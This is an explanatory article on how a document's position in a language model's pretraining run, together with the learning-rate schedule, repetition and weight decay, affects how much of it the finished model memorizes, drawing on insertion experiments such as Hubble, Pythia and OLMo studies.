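# How a Document's Position in Pretraining Changes Its Lasting Effect on a Language Model

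## How a pretraining run orders its text

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Before training it to hold a conversation, its developer trains it on a very large collection of documents, mostly web pages, in a phase called pretraining. The model processes the collection in sequence over days or weeks. Its weights (the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its predictions) change slightly after each portion, so they change many thousands of times between the first document and the last. A document's position in that sequence, given as a fraction of the run from 0 to 1, may therefore affect how much of the document the finished model retains. This matters to people concerned about models reproducing private text, and to developers choosing which documents to put last.

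### Tokens, loss and steps

A program called a tokenizer first splits every document into tokens, which are words or parts of words. During pretraining, the model receives a sequence of tokens and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in a hundred gives 4.6, and a probability of one gives zero. Because the text supplies the right answers, nobody has to label it, and developers can train on trillions of tokens.

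The model processes many sequences at once, in a batch. The training software averages the loss over the batch, uses the gradient to find which direction of change in each weight would lower that average, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. Each such update is called a step.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights. The first stage of training covered 500 billion tokens of general web text in about 119,000 steps. Each step used a batch of 4,194,304 tokens, made up of 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens. A document of 1,000 tokens filled about one four-thousandth of a batch. If the collection held a single copy, the model trained on it at only one step, where its effect was averaged with that of thousands of unrelated documents.

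### From the crawl to the batch

Few developers publish how they turn a raw web crawl into an ordered stream of tokens. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its open models, and *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the document counts. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Simple rules removed spam, adult sites, repetitive pages, very short or very long pages, and pages not in English, leaving 38.7 billion. Exact deduplication, which keeps one copy of any set of identical documents, cut this to 12.8 billion. A fuzzy pass then grouped near-identical documents and kept only the most recently crawled one in each group, leaving 9.8 billion. The last pass deleted long passages that recurred across the collection, such as page headers and footers. About 9.7 billion documents remained, roughly 4% of the original number.

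The team used automatic classifiers to sort the documents that passed the filters into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, then trained many tiny models on different mixtures to find the proportions that scored best on benchmarks. Within a topic, they favoured the text with the highest quality scores and repeated some of it. Under one example curve in the report, the bottom 40% is discarded and the top 5% is used seven times. The final pretraining mix held 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion distinct documents, out of a pool of almost ten billion that included academic PDFs and code.

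Developers decide, directly or through rules they write, which stage a document goes into and how many copies of it appear. Software then sets its position within the stage by shuffling the text with a pseudo-random procedure that starts from a number called a seed. Changing the seed gives every document a new position. For their model with 32 billion weights, the Olmo team ran one late stage twice with different data-order seeds and averaged the resulting weights, so a document in that stage has two positions. The software also packs the text, usually by joining documents end to end with a marker between them and cutting the result into sequences of the fixed length the model accepts. A long document can continue into a second sequence, and a short one shares its sequence with unrelated documents.

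Shuffling affects how well a model learns from its training text. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained small models on the same text the same number of times and changed only the arrangement. Replaying blocks of text back to back, instead of spreading the repeats over the run, raised loss on unseen text by up to 0.46 bits per byte (loss in base-2 units per byte of text). They treat differences below 0.002 bits per byte as too small to resolve.

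An epoch is one pass through the whole collection. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) notes that early large models mostly trained for a single epoch. Olmo 3's schedule still targets one, though its mix already contains repeated copies of its best pages. But Chai and Xiong write that pretraining increasingly repeats data, and they find a second epoch nearly as valuable as fresh text, with a repeated token worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one. Repeats fell to half the value of fresh tokens only after four or five epochs at small training budgets, and after about ten at the largest budget they tried. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) claims that developers have exhausted the high-quality public text and must now train for several epochs. This seems at odds with Olmo 3, whose team left at least a third of its tokens unused, but both can be true if only the good text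 has run short. An ordinary web page probably still appears once, while a high-scoring page may appear several times, at scattered positions.

"Once" also refers only to a document's exact wording. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* points out that even aggressive deduplication leaves near-copies, paraphrased templates and pages that repeat the same information. A claim found on fifty sites can therefore appear at fifty positions in the run, even if each page appears only once.

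### The learning rate and its schedules

The gradient gives the direction in which to move the weights, and how far they move depends on the learning rate, a small number that developers vary over the run according to a schedule.

Nearly every schedule starts with a warmup, in which the learning rate rises linearly from zero to its peak. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 1 to 5% of the steps as the usual length and explains that the training algorithm needs this time to reliably estimate the typical size of the gradients. Tice and colleagues warmed up over 1% of the steps, about 1,200, to a peak of 0.0003.

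Schedules differ in how they change the learning rate after the warmup. Cosine decay lowers it along half a cosine wave, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again toward a floor. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) describes a cosine that ends at a tenth of the peak as the predominant choice, and names GPT-3, Chinchilla and Llama 2 among the models that used it. Linear decay lowers the rate to zero in a straight line. Step decay holds the rate constant and cuts it abruptly at chosen milestones. It is common in computer vision and rarer in language models. Warmup-stable-decay (WSD), which *MiniCPM* (2024) named, holds the rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it in a short final phase.

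Leaving out the warmup, and with typical or illustrative settings, the rate at five positions works out as follows, as a share of its peak:

| Schedule | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine decay to a tenth | 87% | 55% | 23% | 12% | 10% |
| Linear decay to zero | 75% | 50% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Step decay, one cut to a tenth at 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 10% |
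| WSD, linear decay to zero from 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |

Documents at the same position in two runs can be trained on at quite different learning rates. At position 0.75, the learning rate as a fraction of its peak is about four times higher under WSD than under cosine decay.

Developers choose between these schedules partly for convenience. A cosine schedule requires a planned end point, which the developer must set by the time warmup finishes, as *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) points out. But plans can change during training. The Olmo 3 team began its model with 7 billion weights on a cosine meant for 5 trillion tokens, then stretched the second half to reach 5.93 trillion, and it cut the larger model's cosine off early. WSD doesn't require the end point to be set in advance. *Power Scheduler* (2024) notes that a developer can begin the decay at any time,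 look at the result, and later return to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before the decay and continue training.

The final phase, when the learning rate falls, matters a great deal for quality. *MiniCPM* reports a sudden drop in loss once the rate begins to fall. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) finds a similar drop on text the model had not trained on, and puts the usual length of the phase at around 20% of the run. Bergsma and colleagues instead prefer linear decay to zero, which beat the alternatives at the dataset sizes that make best use of compute when the peak rate was tuned for each schedule. With it, a model with 610 million weights reached a lower loss on 80 tokens per weight than it did on 200 tokens per weight with decay to only a tenth of the peak. Their largest model had 1.7 billion weights, so any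 estimate of the reduction in training tokens for much larger models is an extrapolation.

Pretraining runs usually turn gradients into weight changes with an algorithm called AdamW. For each weight, AdamW keeps a running average of recent gradients, which smooths out the noise of single batches. It divides that average by an estimate of the gradient's typical size, so that weights with usually small gradients still change. It also shrinks the weights very slightly toward zero at every step, which is called weight decay, and the strength of this shrinking rises and falls with the learning rate. Where weight decay applies, each later step slightly shrinks the changes that an early document made to the weights. Some runs depart from this recipe. Olmo 3 exempts its embeddings, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, from weight decay, and Chai and Xiong used a newer algorithm, Muon,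 for the large matrices inside their models.

### The stages of a run

Most current runs have more than one stage. One example is the training of Tice and colleagues' models, which were built to test whether text about AI affects a model's behaviour. Pretraining covered 500 billion tokens, while a cosine schedule lowered the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.000012. Mid-training then used 50 billion tokens, in sequences eight times longer. Half of that text was long documents from the same web corpus, nearly all the rest came from a higher-quality collection, and one billion tokens were multiple-choice questions. The learning rate went back up to 0.000225, almost nineteen times its level at the end of pretraining, and then fell to zero. Counting the two stages as one run, mid-training begins at position 0.91.

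Post-training came last. The model trained on about two million conversations, some 4 billion tokens over two passes, and then on roughly 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. This stage turns a predictor of text into an assistant, and it is tiny compared with pretraining.

The vocabulary for the late stages is inconsistent, mostly because "annealing" has two meanings. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses it for lowering the learning rate. Wolfe (2026), in *Notes on Midtraining*, uses it for changing how often each source of text appears in the mix. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, use it for both, understandably, since developers tend to do the two at once. "Learning-rate decay" for the first and "annealing data" for the text are less ambiguous.

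Researchers disagree about whether mid-training is a separate stage. Mo and colleagues argue that it is distinct and coherent. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, agree, although they call the concept "theoretically nebulous" and show that three developers used the term differently. For Phi-3.5 it meant adding multilingual and long documents, for Yi-Lightning a transitional period of controlled shifts in the data, and for OLMo 2 a combination of learning-rate decay and data mixing. Tu, Zhang and colleagues define mid-training as training that keeps the next-token objective, mixes in some of the earlier general text (known as replay), and carries over the learning-rate dynamics of pretraining. That last feature is meant to separate it from continued pretraining, which trains a finished model further without regard to how its first run was set up. Wolfe finds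 the boundary "somewhat blurry" and draws it mainly by whether the original developer planned the extra training. Tice and colleagues use the term but count mid-training text as pretraining data.

The learning-rate criterion is not very reliable. Tice and colleagues restarted the rate at a much higher level, and so did the Olmo team, whose smaller model finished pretraining at 0.00003 and began mid-training at about 0.0002. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* warns that raising the rate again to resume training can cause loss spikes and "unlearning behaviors". A document's lasting effect depends less on the name of its training stage than on the learning rate when the model trains on it and what the model trains on afterwards.

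A document's lasting effect depends on how much it changes the model when it is trained on and how much of that change remains at the end of the run. The initial change depends on the learning rate at that step, the document's share of the batch, and how badly the model predicted it. How much remains depends on the number of later steps, their learning rates, weight decay, and updates from other text. Under linear decay to zero, a document at position 0.3 arrives when the learning rate is at 70% of its peak and 70% of the run is still to come. At position 0.95, the rate is at 5% of its peak and only 5% of the run remains. Bergsma and colleagues treat the finished weights as a weighted combination of every update in the run. They stress that each update's share depends on the whole schedule, so the learning rate at a single step is not enough to determine which of the two documents has the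 larger lasting effect.

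## Experiments that measure how memorized text fades

Researchers measure a document's lasting effect by inserting known text at a known position in a training run. They save checkpoints as the run continues and compare the model with one that never trained on the text. In most of these experiments, the effect of the text fades once the model stops training on it. Results vary more on how much position matters to the finished model, partly because the teams measured different things.

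### Measures of memorization

Memorization, in this literature, is a measurable effect of having trained on one specific text. A low loss on the text isn't enough to show it. A model predicts a standard software licence well whether or not one particular copy was in its training data, because it trained on many others. The usual remedy is to ask how the same model would have done without the text. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, define memorization as a difference between two log-likelihoods:

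memorization = log-likelihood of the text after training on it − log-likelihood of the text had the model never trained on it

Log-likelihood is the loss with its sign reversed, so a positive result means training on the text made the model better at predicting it. Dividing the difference by the text's length in tokens gives a value in nats per token, where a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of the loss. A gain of 0.02 nats per token means the model gives each token of the text about 2% more probability, on average, than it otherwise would. A given model either trained on the text or didn't, so researchers can't observe the second term and have to estimate it or train a second model.

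Comparing a model with a nearly identical one can overstate how much it learned from a particular document. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated an official training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with 1 billion weights, after swapping in thousands of their own documents. They compared the result with the released model, which had gone through the same stage with the same data order. The new model predicted scientific papers that were never inserted 0.042 nats per token better than the released model did, because its training data contained more papers of that sort. Inserted papers improved by only 0.023 nats per token more than matched papers that were randomly left out. Most of the raw improvement on an inserted paper therefore came from training on other papers like it.

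Exposure is a measure for made-up secrets. The experimenter invents a large set of possible strings, called canaries, picks one at random and inserts it into the training data. After training, the experimenter ranks every string in the set by the model's loss on it, lowest first. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, give the formula as

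exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the inserted canary)

Suppose the set holds 1,024 strings. If the inserted string has the lowest loss, its rank is 1 and its exposure is 10 − 0 = 10. At rank 32 the exposure is 10 − 5 = 5. At rank 512 it is 1, about what a model that never saw the string would give. Each one-point drop in exposure doubles the number of guesses an attacker would need to find the secret. Because some strings are easier to predict than others, Jagielski and colleagues subtract each string's average loss across several models trained without canaries before they rank the strings.

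In the strictest tests, an experimenter gives the model the opening of a passage and checks whether it continues the passage word for word. A string is "k-eidetic" memorized if some prompt makes the model produce it and it appears in at most k training examples. Tirumala and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, used a looser measure called exact memorization, which is the share of contexts in which the model's top-ranked token is the actual next token. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Memorization in deep learning*, object that this is simply accuracy, because it also counts the many tokens a model can predict correctly in a sentence it has never seen. Lesci and colleagues similarly point out that reproduction tests in general assume the model would never have produced the string without training on it. That assumption is reasonable for a long, odd passage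 but doubtful for a short or predictable one.

Jagielski and colleagues define forgetting by how often an attack on the model succeeds. In a membership inference attack, someone with access to a model tries to tell whether a given text was in its training data, typically by checking whether the model's loss on the text is suspiciously low. A training algorithm (A, α, k)-forgets an example if, k steps after it last uses the example, attack A succeeds at a rate no higher than α. For example, α might be 55% for an attack that would be right half the time by chance. If the attack is right 80% of the time just after the model trains on a text and 54% of the time 8,000 steps later, the algorithm has forgotten the text within those 8,000 steps at the 55% level.

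The definition is deliberately weaker than other privacy standards. Differential privacy limits every possible attack from the moment of training, but this definition depends on the attack the experimenter uses, so a better attack could find a trace that the first one missed. Examples that the model never memorized also count as forgotten immediately, so the team focused on examples that their attacks could detect at first.

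### The first insertion experiments

Early examples might leave a lasting trace because they steer early training, or thousands of later updates might erase that trace. To find out, Jagielski and colleagues trained pairs of models that were identical except that one received a small set of extra examples. They then continued training both on ordinary data and ran the attack at each stage.

Their first test used ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on a million-odd images for 90 epochs of about 5,000 steps each. At epoch 50 they trained it on one extra batch of images, repeated ten times. The attack then identified the inserted images with very high precision (the share of its positive verdicts that were right), which fell to about 65% over ten epochs. For a speech recognizer, they added 320 artificial utterances, read aloud by a text-to-speech program, to the training data and removed them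 after 50,000 steps. Utterances repeated 20 times had an exposure of 14.0 at that point. Their exposure fell to 5.6 within 10,000 steps, which made them about 330 times harder to guess, and to roughly 2 after another 40,000.

The team trained a small language model, with 110 million weights, for a single epoch of 83,216 steps on web text from which they had removed near-duplicates. They inserted a batch of 4,096 examples made up of 256 different canaries, which are strings of random tokens, each appearing between 1 and 100 times. They made separate insertions 10%, 50% and 90% of the way through the run. The canaries reached an exposure (a measure of memorization) of only about 2 and fell back to the level of random guessing within 10,000 steps. A canary inserted at the 90% point has about 8,300 steps left, so it could still be slightly exposed when the run ends.

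It made little difference whether the canaries were inserted 10% or 50% of the way through that run. This is consistent with fading that takes at most about an eighth of the run, because both insertion points leave plenty of time for it. In image experiments, examples seen later in training took longer to fade, though this effect levelled off from epoch 40.

Repetition mattered more than position. Repeated examples were more exposed at first and faded more slowly. The attack had higher precision 20,000 steps after the image classifier trained on ten copies of an image than 200 steps after it trained on a single copy. Images that are hard for a fully trained model to classify also faded more slowly than easy ones. Estimates based on typical text will therefore overstate how fast an unusual, repeated text fades.

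The learning rate had an effect only where it changed sharply. The image classifier's schedule cut the rate tenfold at epoch 60. Images inserted just before the cut were still easy to detect after 14,000 steps, while images inserted just after it faded much faster. Updates after the cut are a tenth the size of those before it, so they do less to erase the earlier ones.

Jagielski and colleagues concluded that text seen early in a very large run may gain some privacy at the expense of text seen late. They add that their attacks can't prove that a model has forgotten anything, and that an attacker who knew the exact order of the training data could do much better. At about the same time, Tirumala and colleagues also found that large language models forget examples from early in training. They measured whether a model could reproduce a text, so they would have missed any text that the model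 no longer reproduced but still predicted unusually well.

### The Hubble suite

The random strings in these experiments were useful because nothing else in the training data resembled them, but few people worry about random strings. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built *Hubble*, a family of open models, to study text that people do worry about. They trained each "perturbed" model on the same web text as a matching "standard" model, plus passages from books and Wikipedia, invented biographies, court records, chat logs and benchmark questions. They randomly assigned each added text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Texts assigned zero copies serve as a control because they come from the same sources as the inserted ones.

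To keep the copy counts accurate, the team searched the web corpus for matches with the texts they planned to insert and removed 7,540 documents. They inserted each copy between two ordinary documents in a training sequence, with the usual end-of-document markers around it, and put at most one copy in each sequence. The insertions totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of a 100-billion-token run, and models trained with them scored about as well as the standard ones on general benchmarks.

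The number of copies needed to leave a detectable trace depends on the model's size. The table gives results for passages from little-read Project Gutenberg books in models trained on 500 billion tokens, with the copies spread throughout training. The score is the AUC of a simple loss-based attack, which is the chance that the attack ranks a passage the model trained on above one it didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

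| Copies in training | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hubble, 1 billion weights | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Hubble, 8 billion weights | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The smaller model needed about four times as many copies to reach the same score. With a single copy, the attack did little better than guessing on either model. With the same insertions, the model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less on nearly every test than the one trained on 100 billion, an effect the Hubble team calls dilution.

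To test the effect of position, the team trained six more models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. One model received all its insertions in the first half of the run, another in the second half, and the other four each in a different quarter. Every run had 48,000 steps and a cosine schedule that lowered the learning rate from a peak of 0.0004 to a tenth of that. When the insertions were confined to a quarter of the run, a text with 256 copies appeared about once every 47 steps, compared with once every 188 steps in the ordinary perturbed model.

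The team then tested saved checkpoints at intervals of 2,000 steps, using Wikipedia passages and news paraphrases that had each been inserted 256 times. They measured the log-likelihood of the passages. For each paraphrase, they had inserted one of two sentences with the same meaning, and they checked whether the model gave that sentence the higher probability. In all four quarter-run models, both measures rose while the copies were being inserted, peaked after the last copy, and then declined.

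The decline depended on how much training was left. When the insertions all fell in the first quarter, followed by about 36,000 steps (75 billion tokens) of other text, the finished model showed no memorization of them, even of texts it had trained on 256 times. When they all fell in the last quarter, the finished model memorized and reproduced more of them than the ordinary perturbed model, whose copies were spread out. This happened even though each late copy moved the weights less, since the learning rate on that schedule is only between about a quarter and a tenth of its peak in the last quarter.

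The comparison with the ordinary perturbed model, however, mixes the effect of more recent copies with the effect of denser ones. The ordinary model was trained on only about 64 of a text's 256 copies in its last quarter, while the late-insertion model was trained on all 256 in that quarter. Comparing insertion in the first and last quarters avoids this problem because the copies were equally dense in both. But it can't separate the effect of less training after the copies from the effect of a lower learning rate during that training, since every model used the same learning rate schedule.

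*Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) describes a much smaller experiment that varied the order of the training data and how strongly earlier learning decayed at each step. Every 600-step run used the same 153,600 samples, with extra repeats of one target pattern placed early, evenly or late. Without decay, the model's final probability for the pattern was only 0.019 higher with late repeats than with early ones. With decay, it was 0.42 for early repeats, 0.64 for evenly spaced ones and 0.72 for late ones, but the probability of the background material fell from 0.51 with early repeats to 0.14 with late ones. These toy runs don't measure how fast a real model forgets, but they show that order alone can matter a great deal, and that it matters because earlier learning fades.

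Based on their results, the Hubble team advises developers with sensitive text in their data to dilute it by training on more text and to place it early in training. Lesci and colleagues also recommend early placement for any text that a developer wants to train on without memorizing.

The advice about order is sound but hard to apply to ordinary web data, because the developer must know which text is sensitive and could often just remove it once it's identified. The protection also depends on no other copy appearing later in training, and moving one copy of a private address to the front does nothing about the copies on other web pages. The Hubble team describes its tests as a lower bound on what a model has memorized, so a stronger test might find memorized insertions in the model that trained on them early.

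### Two readings of the Pythia models

The advice to move sensitive text to the front of a run also conflicts with an earlier result. *Pythia* (Biderman et al., 2023) introduced eight open models with between 70 million and 12 billion weights, released with their training data, the order of that data, and many checkpoints. It reported that a sequence's position in the run made no difference to whether the model memorized it well enough to reproduce it verbatim. If that were generally true, moving sensitive text would achieve nothing.

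Lesci and colleagues studied the same models and reached the opposite conclusion. They trained no models themselves and used difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics that compares how two groups change over time. For each group of training sequences, they measured how the model's average log-likelihood changed from just before it trained on them to a later checkpoint. They then subtracted the change over the same period for sequences that the model never trained on.

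Suppose a model's log-likelihood for a group of training sequences rises from −5,000 to −4,900 between two checkpoints, a gain of 100 nats. Over the same period, its log-likelihood for sequences it never trained on rises from −5,010 to −4,940, a gain of 70, because the model is getting better at English in general. The method subtracts the second gain from the first and attributes the remaining 30 nats to training on the first group. This assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount if the model had trained on neither, which is reasonable when sequences are assigned to groups at random, as in a shuffled run.

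The team repeated this for many groups and checkpoints to build what they call a memorization profile, a grid showing how much of each group's effect remained at each later point in the run. Instantaneous memorization is the effect measured right after the model trains on a group, persistent memorization is the effect at any later checkpoint, and residual memorization is what remains at the end. They used the Pythia models trained on deduplicated text, sampled 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 unseen ones, and followed them over 95,000 steps, or one epoch.

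Instantaneous memorization was strongest early in the run and weakened along with the learning rate. Persistent memorization fell at first, then levelled off about 25,000 steps (some 50 billion tokens) after the model trained on the text. It was greater in the larger models, and the team detected none in the smallest. At the end of the epoch, the last groups were the most memorized, and the residual effect was no longer statistically significant for many of the earlier groups.

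Lesci and colleagues hypothesize that the learning rate explains this pattern. At a high rate, each new batch changes the weights a lot, so it has a strong immediate effect but also overwrites more of what came before. Both effects weaken as the rate falls. This hypothesis can't be tested with the observational data because all the Pythia models had the same learning rate schedule.

The method limits what the result can show about early text. Each group's estimate rests on only about 100 sequences, so an effect that isn't significant may still exist. The team also stopped at step 95,000 of 143,000, because the models then began a second pass through the same text. On a cosine schedule, the learning rate at that step is still between a quarter and a third of its peak, so the profile describes fading in the middle of a run, before the low-rate steps at the end.

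### Why the results differ

Lesci and colleagues think that the measure and the statistics explain their disagreement with the Pythia team. Evidence from Hubble supports them on the measure. In the Hubble model with 8 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, Wikipedia passages with 4 copies in the training data had a significantly lower loss than passages with none. A test of verbatim reproduction on the same passages showed no difference until there were 16 copies. A model reproduces a text verbatim only after its loss on that text has fallen a long way.

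Banaei and colleagues found that reading a passage once lowers the model's loss on it by an average of 0.022 nats per token, which makes each token about 2% more probable. That will rarely change which token the model ranks first, and to recite a passage the model must rank the right token first every time. So when a model recites a passage from its training data, the passage is probably easy to predict or has copies elsewhere in the data. In either case, the position of any one copy hardly matters. A count of recited passages could therefore be flat across the run even if the small effect of each reading fades.

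This account explains much of the Pythia result, but it doesn't make reproduction independent of position. The Hubble models reproduced more of the text they trained on in the last quarter, and *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) also found that text from the end of training is easier to extract. The Hubble team controlled how many copies of each text there were and put them all in one part of the run. In natural data, most passages with enough copies to be reproduced have them spread over the whole run, so it makes little sense to call those passages early or late. The Pythia finding is a fair description of such passages, but it isn't a reason to doubt that a text will fade if all its copies come early.

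The results from Jagielski's language model are also consistent with this. Its canaries had all returned to chance level within 10,000 steps, so those inserted at 10% and at 50% of the run left no trace in the finished model. A study that compares positions in the first half of a run can easily find no difference even if there is a strong recency effect near the end.

The remaining difference is the learning-rate schedule, which was a cosine in both Pythia and Hubble. Under warmup-stable-decay, full-size updates would continue for a while after the model saw text at position 0.7. None of these experiments tested such a schedule, and the positions at which text faded or persisted in them don't transfer to it directly.

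### One reading late in a long run

In October 2026, Banaei and colleagues published the most careful measurement of the effect of a single exposure to a text. They started with a model already pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, far more than any Hubble or Pythia model. They then ran the official mid-training stage of 50 billion tokens, in which the learning rate falls linearly to zero over 23,852 steps. If the two stages are counted as one run, mid-training begins at position 0.988.

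The researchers searched all the data from both stages and removed candidate documents that overlapped with it by 40 words or more. They then grouped candidates into 7,814 pairs of similar source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to add to the training data. They spread copies of the chosen documents across the stage, though most documents had only one copy. Because they reproduced the official order of the data, their run differed from the released one in only 0.135% of its tokens.

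Even with the ideal comparison model, which no outside attacker would have, it was rarely possible to tell whether a particular document had been in the training data. A threshold that flagged 1% of the documents left out of training flagged only 3.8% of those included. Averaging over documents made the evidence much stronger, and 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection four times out of five. The effect of repeating a document grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, at least up to 32. Most individual documents became detectable between four and eight copies.

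The team compared the two runs at 24 checkpoints. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 steps kept at most 21% of their measured peak effect by the end of the stage. The real share was probably lower, because the nearest checkpoint came an average of 495 steps after a document was inserted, when some of its effect had already faded. So at least 79% of the measured peak effect disappeared within the last 1.2% of the model's training text. In a case like this, a document's position as a fraction of the run is a poor guide to how much its effect will fade.

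In the finished model, however, a document's effect depended only weakly on its position in the stage. Banaei and colleagues explain that early documents are trained on at a higher learning rate but are followed by more training, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out over this stage. Someone who looked only at the last checkpoint would therefore conclude that little had faded. In Hubble, by contrast, late text had a strong advantage. The results probably differ because the learning rate here fell linearly to zero, leaving the last documents in the stage with very little effect, while Hubble's rate never went below a tenth of its peak. The amount of repetition also differed, since Hubble's clearest results come from texts with 256 copies and these come mostly from texts with one.

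By contrast, 89% of the average effect of an inserted document remained after the team put both models through the full official post-training recipe. A document at the very end of pretraining should therefore fade much less than an early one.

All the controlled experiments on position used models with about 1 billion weights or fewer, so the evidence for larger ones is indirect. Hubble's model with 8 billion weights memorized texts from fewer copies than the smaller Hubble model did, and memorization in the Pythia models grew stronger and lasted longer as model size increased, up to 12 billion weights. Lesci and colleagues also found that a Pythia model with 410 million weights predicted the memorization profile of the largest one well, so the general shape, with fading early on and a stronger trace from the last part of the run, may well carry over to larger models. But the largest models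 also train on trillions of tokens, so far more later text competes with an early document and wears away its trace. No experiment described here varied model size, dataset size and position together.

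## Why an early document's effect shrinks

An early document's effect shrinks for two main reasons. The training algorithm slightly reduces everything the model has learned so far at every step, and later text moves the weights away from where the document left them. The insertion experiments measure the combined result, so separating the two causes requires arithmetic and a different kind of experiment.

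### Weight decay

At every step, AdamW multiplies each weight by a number just below one (weight decay) and then adds an update based on recent gradients. Write θₜ for the weights after step t, ηₜ for the learning rate at that step, λ for the strength of weight decay, and gₜ for the running average of gradients after AdamW has divided it by their typical size. One step is then

θₜ = (1 − ηₜλ) θₜ₋₁ − ηₜgₜ

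Starting from random weights θ₀, the first two steps give

θ₁ = (1 − η₁λ) θ₀ − η₁g₁

θ₂ = (1 − η₂λ)(1 − η₁λ) θ₀ − (1 − η₂λ) η₁g₁ − η₂g₂

The second step keeps the first update but multiplies it by (1 − η₂λ). A third step multiplies it by (1 − η₃λ), and so on to the end of the run. The finished weights are therefore a weighted sum of the starting weights and every update. The share of update i that survives to the last step, T, is the product of (1 − ηⱼλ) over every later step j:

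sᵢ = (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × (1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, call this product the cumulative weight decay.

For example, take a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, which Bergsma and colleagues describe in *Straight to Zero* as the typical setting for language models. Each step multiplies every earlier update by 0.99997, so the share that survives after n further steps is 0.99997ⁿ, or about e^(−n/33,333). The timescale, over which an update falls to 37% of its original size, is therefore about 33,300 steps. The half-life is 0.693 times that, or about 23,100 steps.

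| Further steps | 1,000 | 10,000 | 23,100 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the update left | 97% | 74% | 50% | 22% | 5% | 0.2% |

If the learning rate varies, the surviving share of an update depends on the sum of all the learning rates after it. Bordt and colleagues prove that this share is at most ε once the number of later steps reaches ln(1/ε) divided by the product of λ and the average later learning rate. With the settings above, an update falls to 1% of its original size after about 153,500 steps. The formula doesn't include the number of tokens in each step. A run with bigger batches covers the same text in fewer steps, so more of each early update survives if the learning rate and weight decay stay the same.

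The weighted sum is a partial account because each update depends on the weights at the time, which depend on every earlier update. An early document could therefore still influence the finished model through the later updates it altered, even after its own update has decayed to almost nothing. Bergsma and colleagues acknowledge this gap but keep the weighted sum because it helps predict their experimental results.

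Weight decay alone is also too slow to explain the insertion experiments. The Hubble model that received all its insertions in the first quarter of the run showed no memorization of them at the end. Yet if Hubble used the typical weight decay of 0.1, its cosine schedule implies that about 55% of an update made at the end of that quarter was still in the weights at the last step.

### Fading faster than weight decay predicts

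Bordt and colleagues tested the role of weight decay directly, in a study of whether benchmark scores are still valid when some of the questions have leaked into the training data. They inserted benchmark questions into the training text between 4 and 144 times each, and compared the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on 10,000 held-out questions. They measured training text in units of 20 tokens per weight, roughly the amount that Chinchilla's developers found makes the best use of compute.

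Their main test of forgetting used a model with 124 million weights, for which one unit is about 2.5 billion tokens. They trained it on one unit of ordinary text, inserted the questions during the second unit, and then continued with ordinary text. After one further unit, the model was still more accurate on the inserted questions than on the held-out ones, however many copies were inserted. After five further units it had no advantage, even on questions it had trained on 144 times. Accuracy is a fairly coarse measure, so a small difference in loss may have remained.

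The team then continued training the model from just after the insertions with four strengths of weight decay, changing nothing else. Stronger weight decay made the questions' effect fade faster. Their plots cover 120 steps for the strongest setting and 62,500 steps for the usual 0.1. At every setting, the measured effect of the questions fell faster than the surviving share of the updates.

When they turned weight decay off, the model still forgot the questions, but somewhat more slowly. After the same five further units, it kept a small, statistically significant advantage on the questions with 144 copies.

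The team ran a similar test on two larger open models, partway through their original pretraining runs. OLMo-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, trained on each question four times, and its accuracy on four benchmarks rose by an average of 17 percentage points. After 25,000 further steps, it had lost 87% of that gain. OLMo-1B, which has about 1.2 billion weights, gained 15 points and lost 96% of the gain in about 3,500 steps. When the team stretched the smaller model's forgetting curve by 5.9, the ratio of the two models' sizes, the curves nearly coincided.

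This suggests that the amount of later text needed to erase a document's effect grows in proportion to the size of the model. Two models are thin evidence for this rule, but if it holds, a model with 405 billion weights would need nearly 60 times as much later text as OLMo-7B to lose the same share of the effect, or several trillion tokens. The effects of documents from the first part of a very long run would still have time to fade, but those of many later documents would not.

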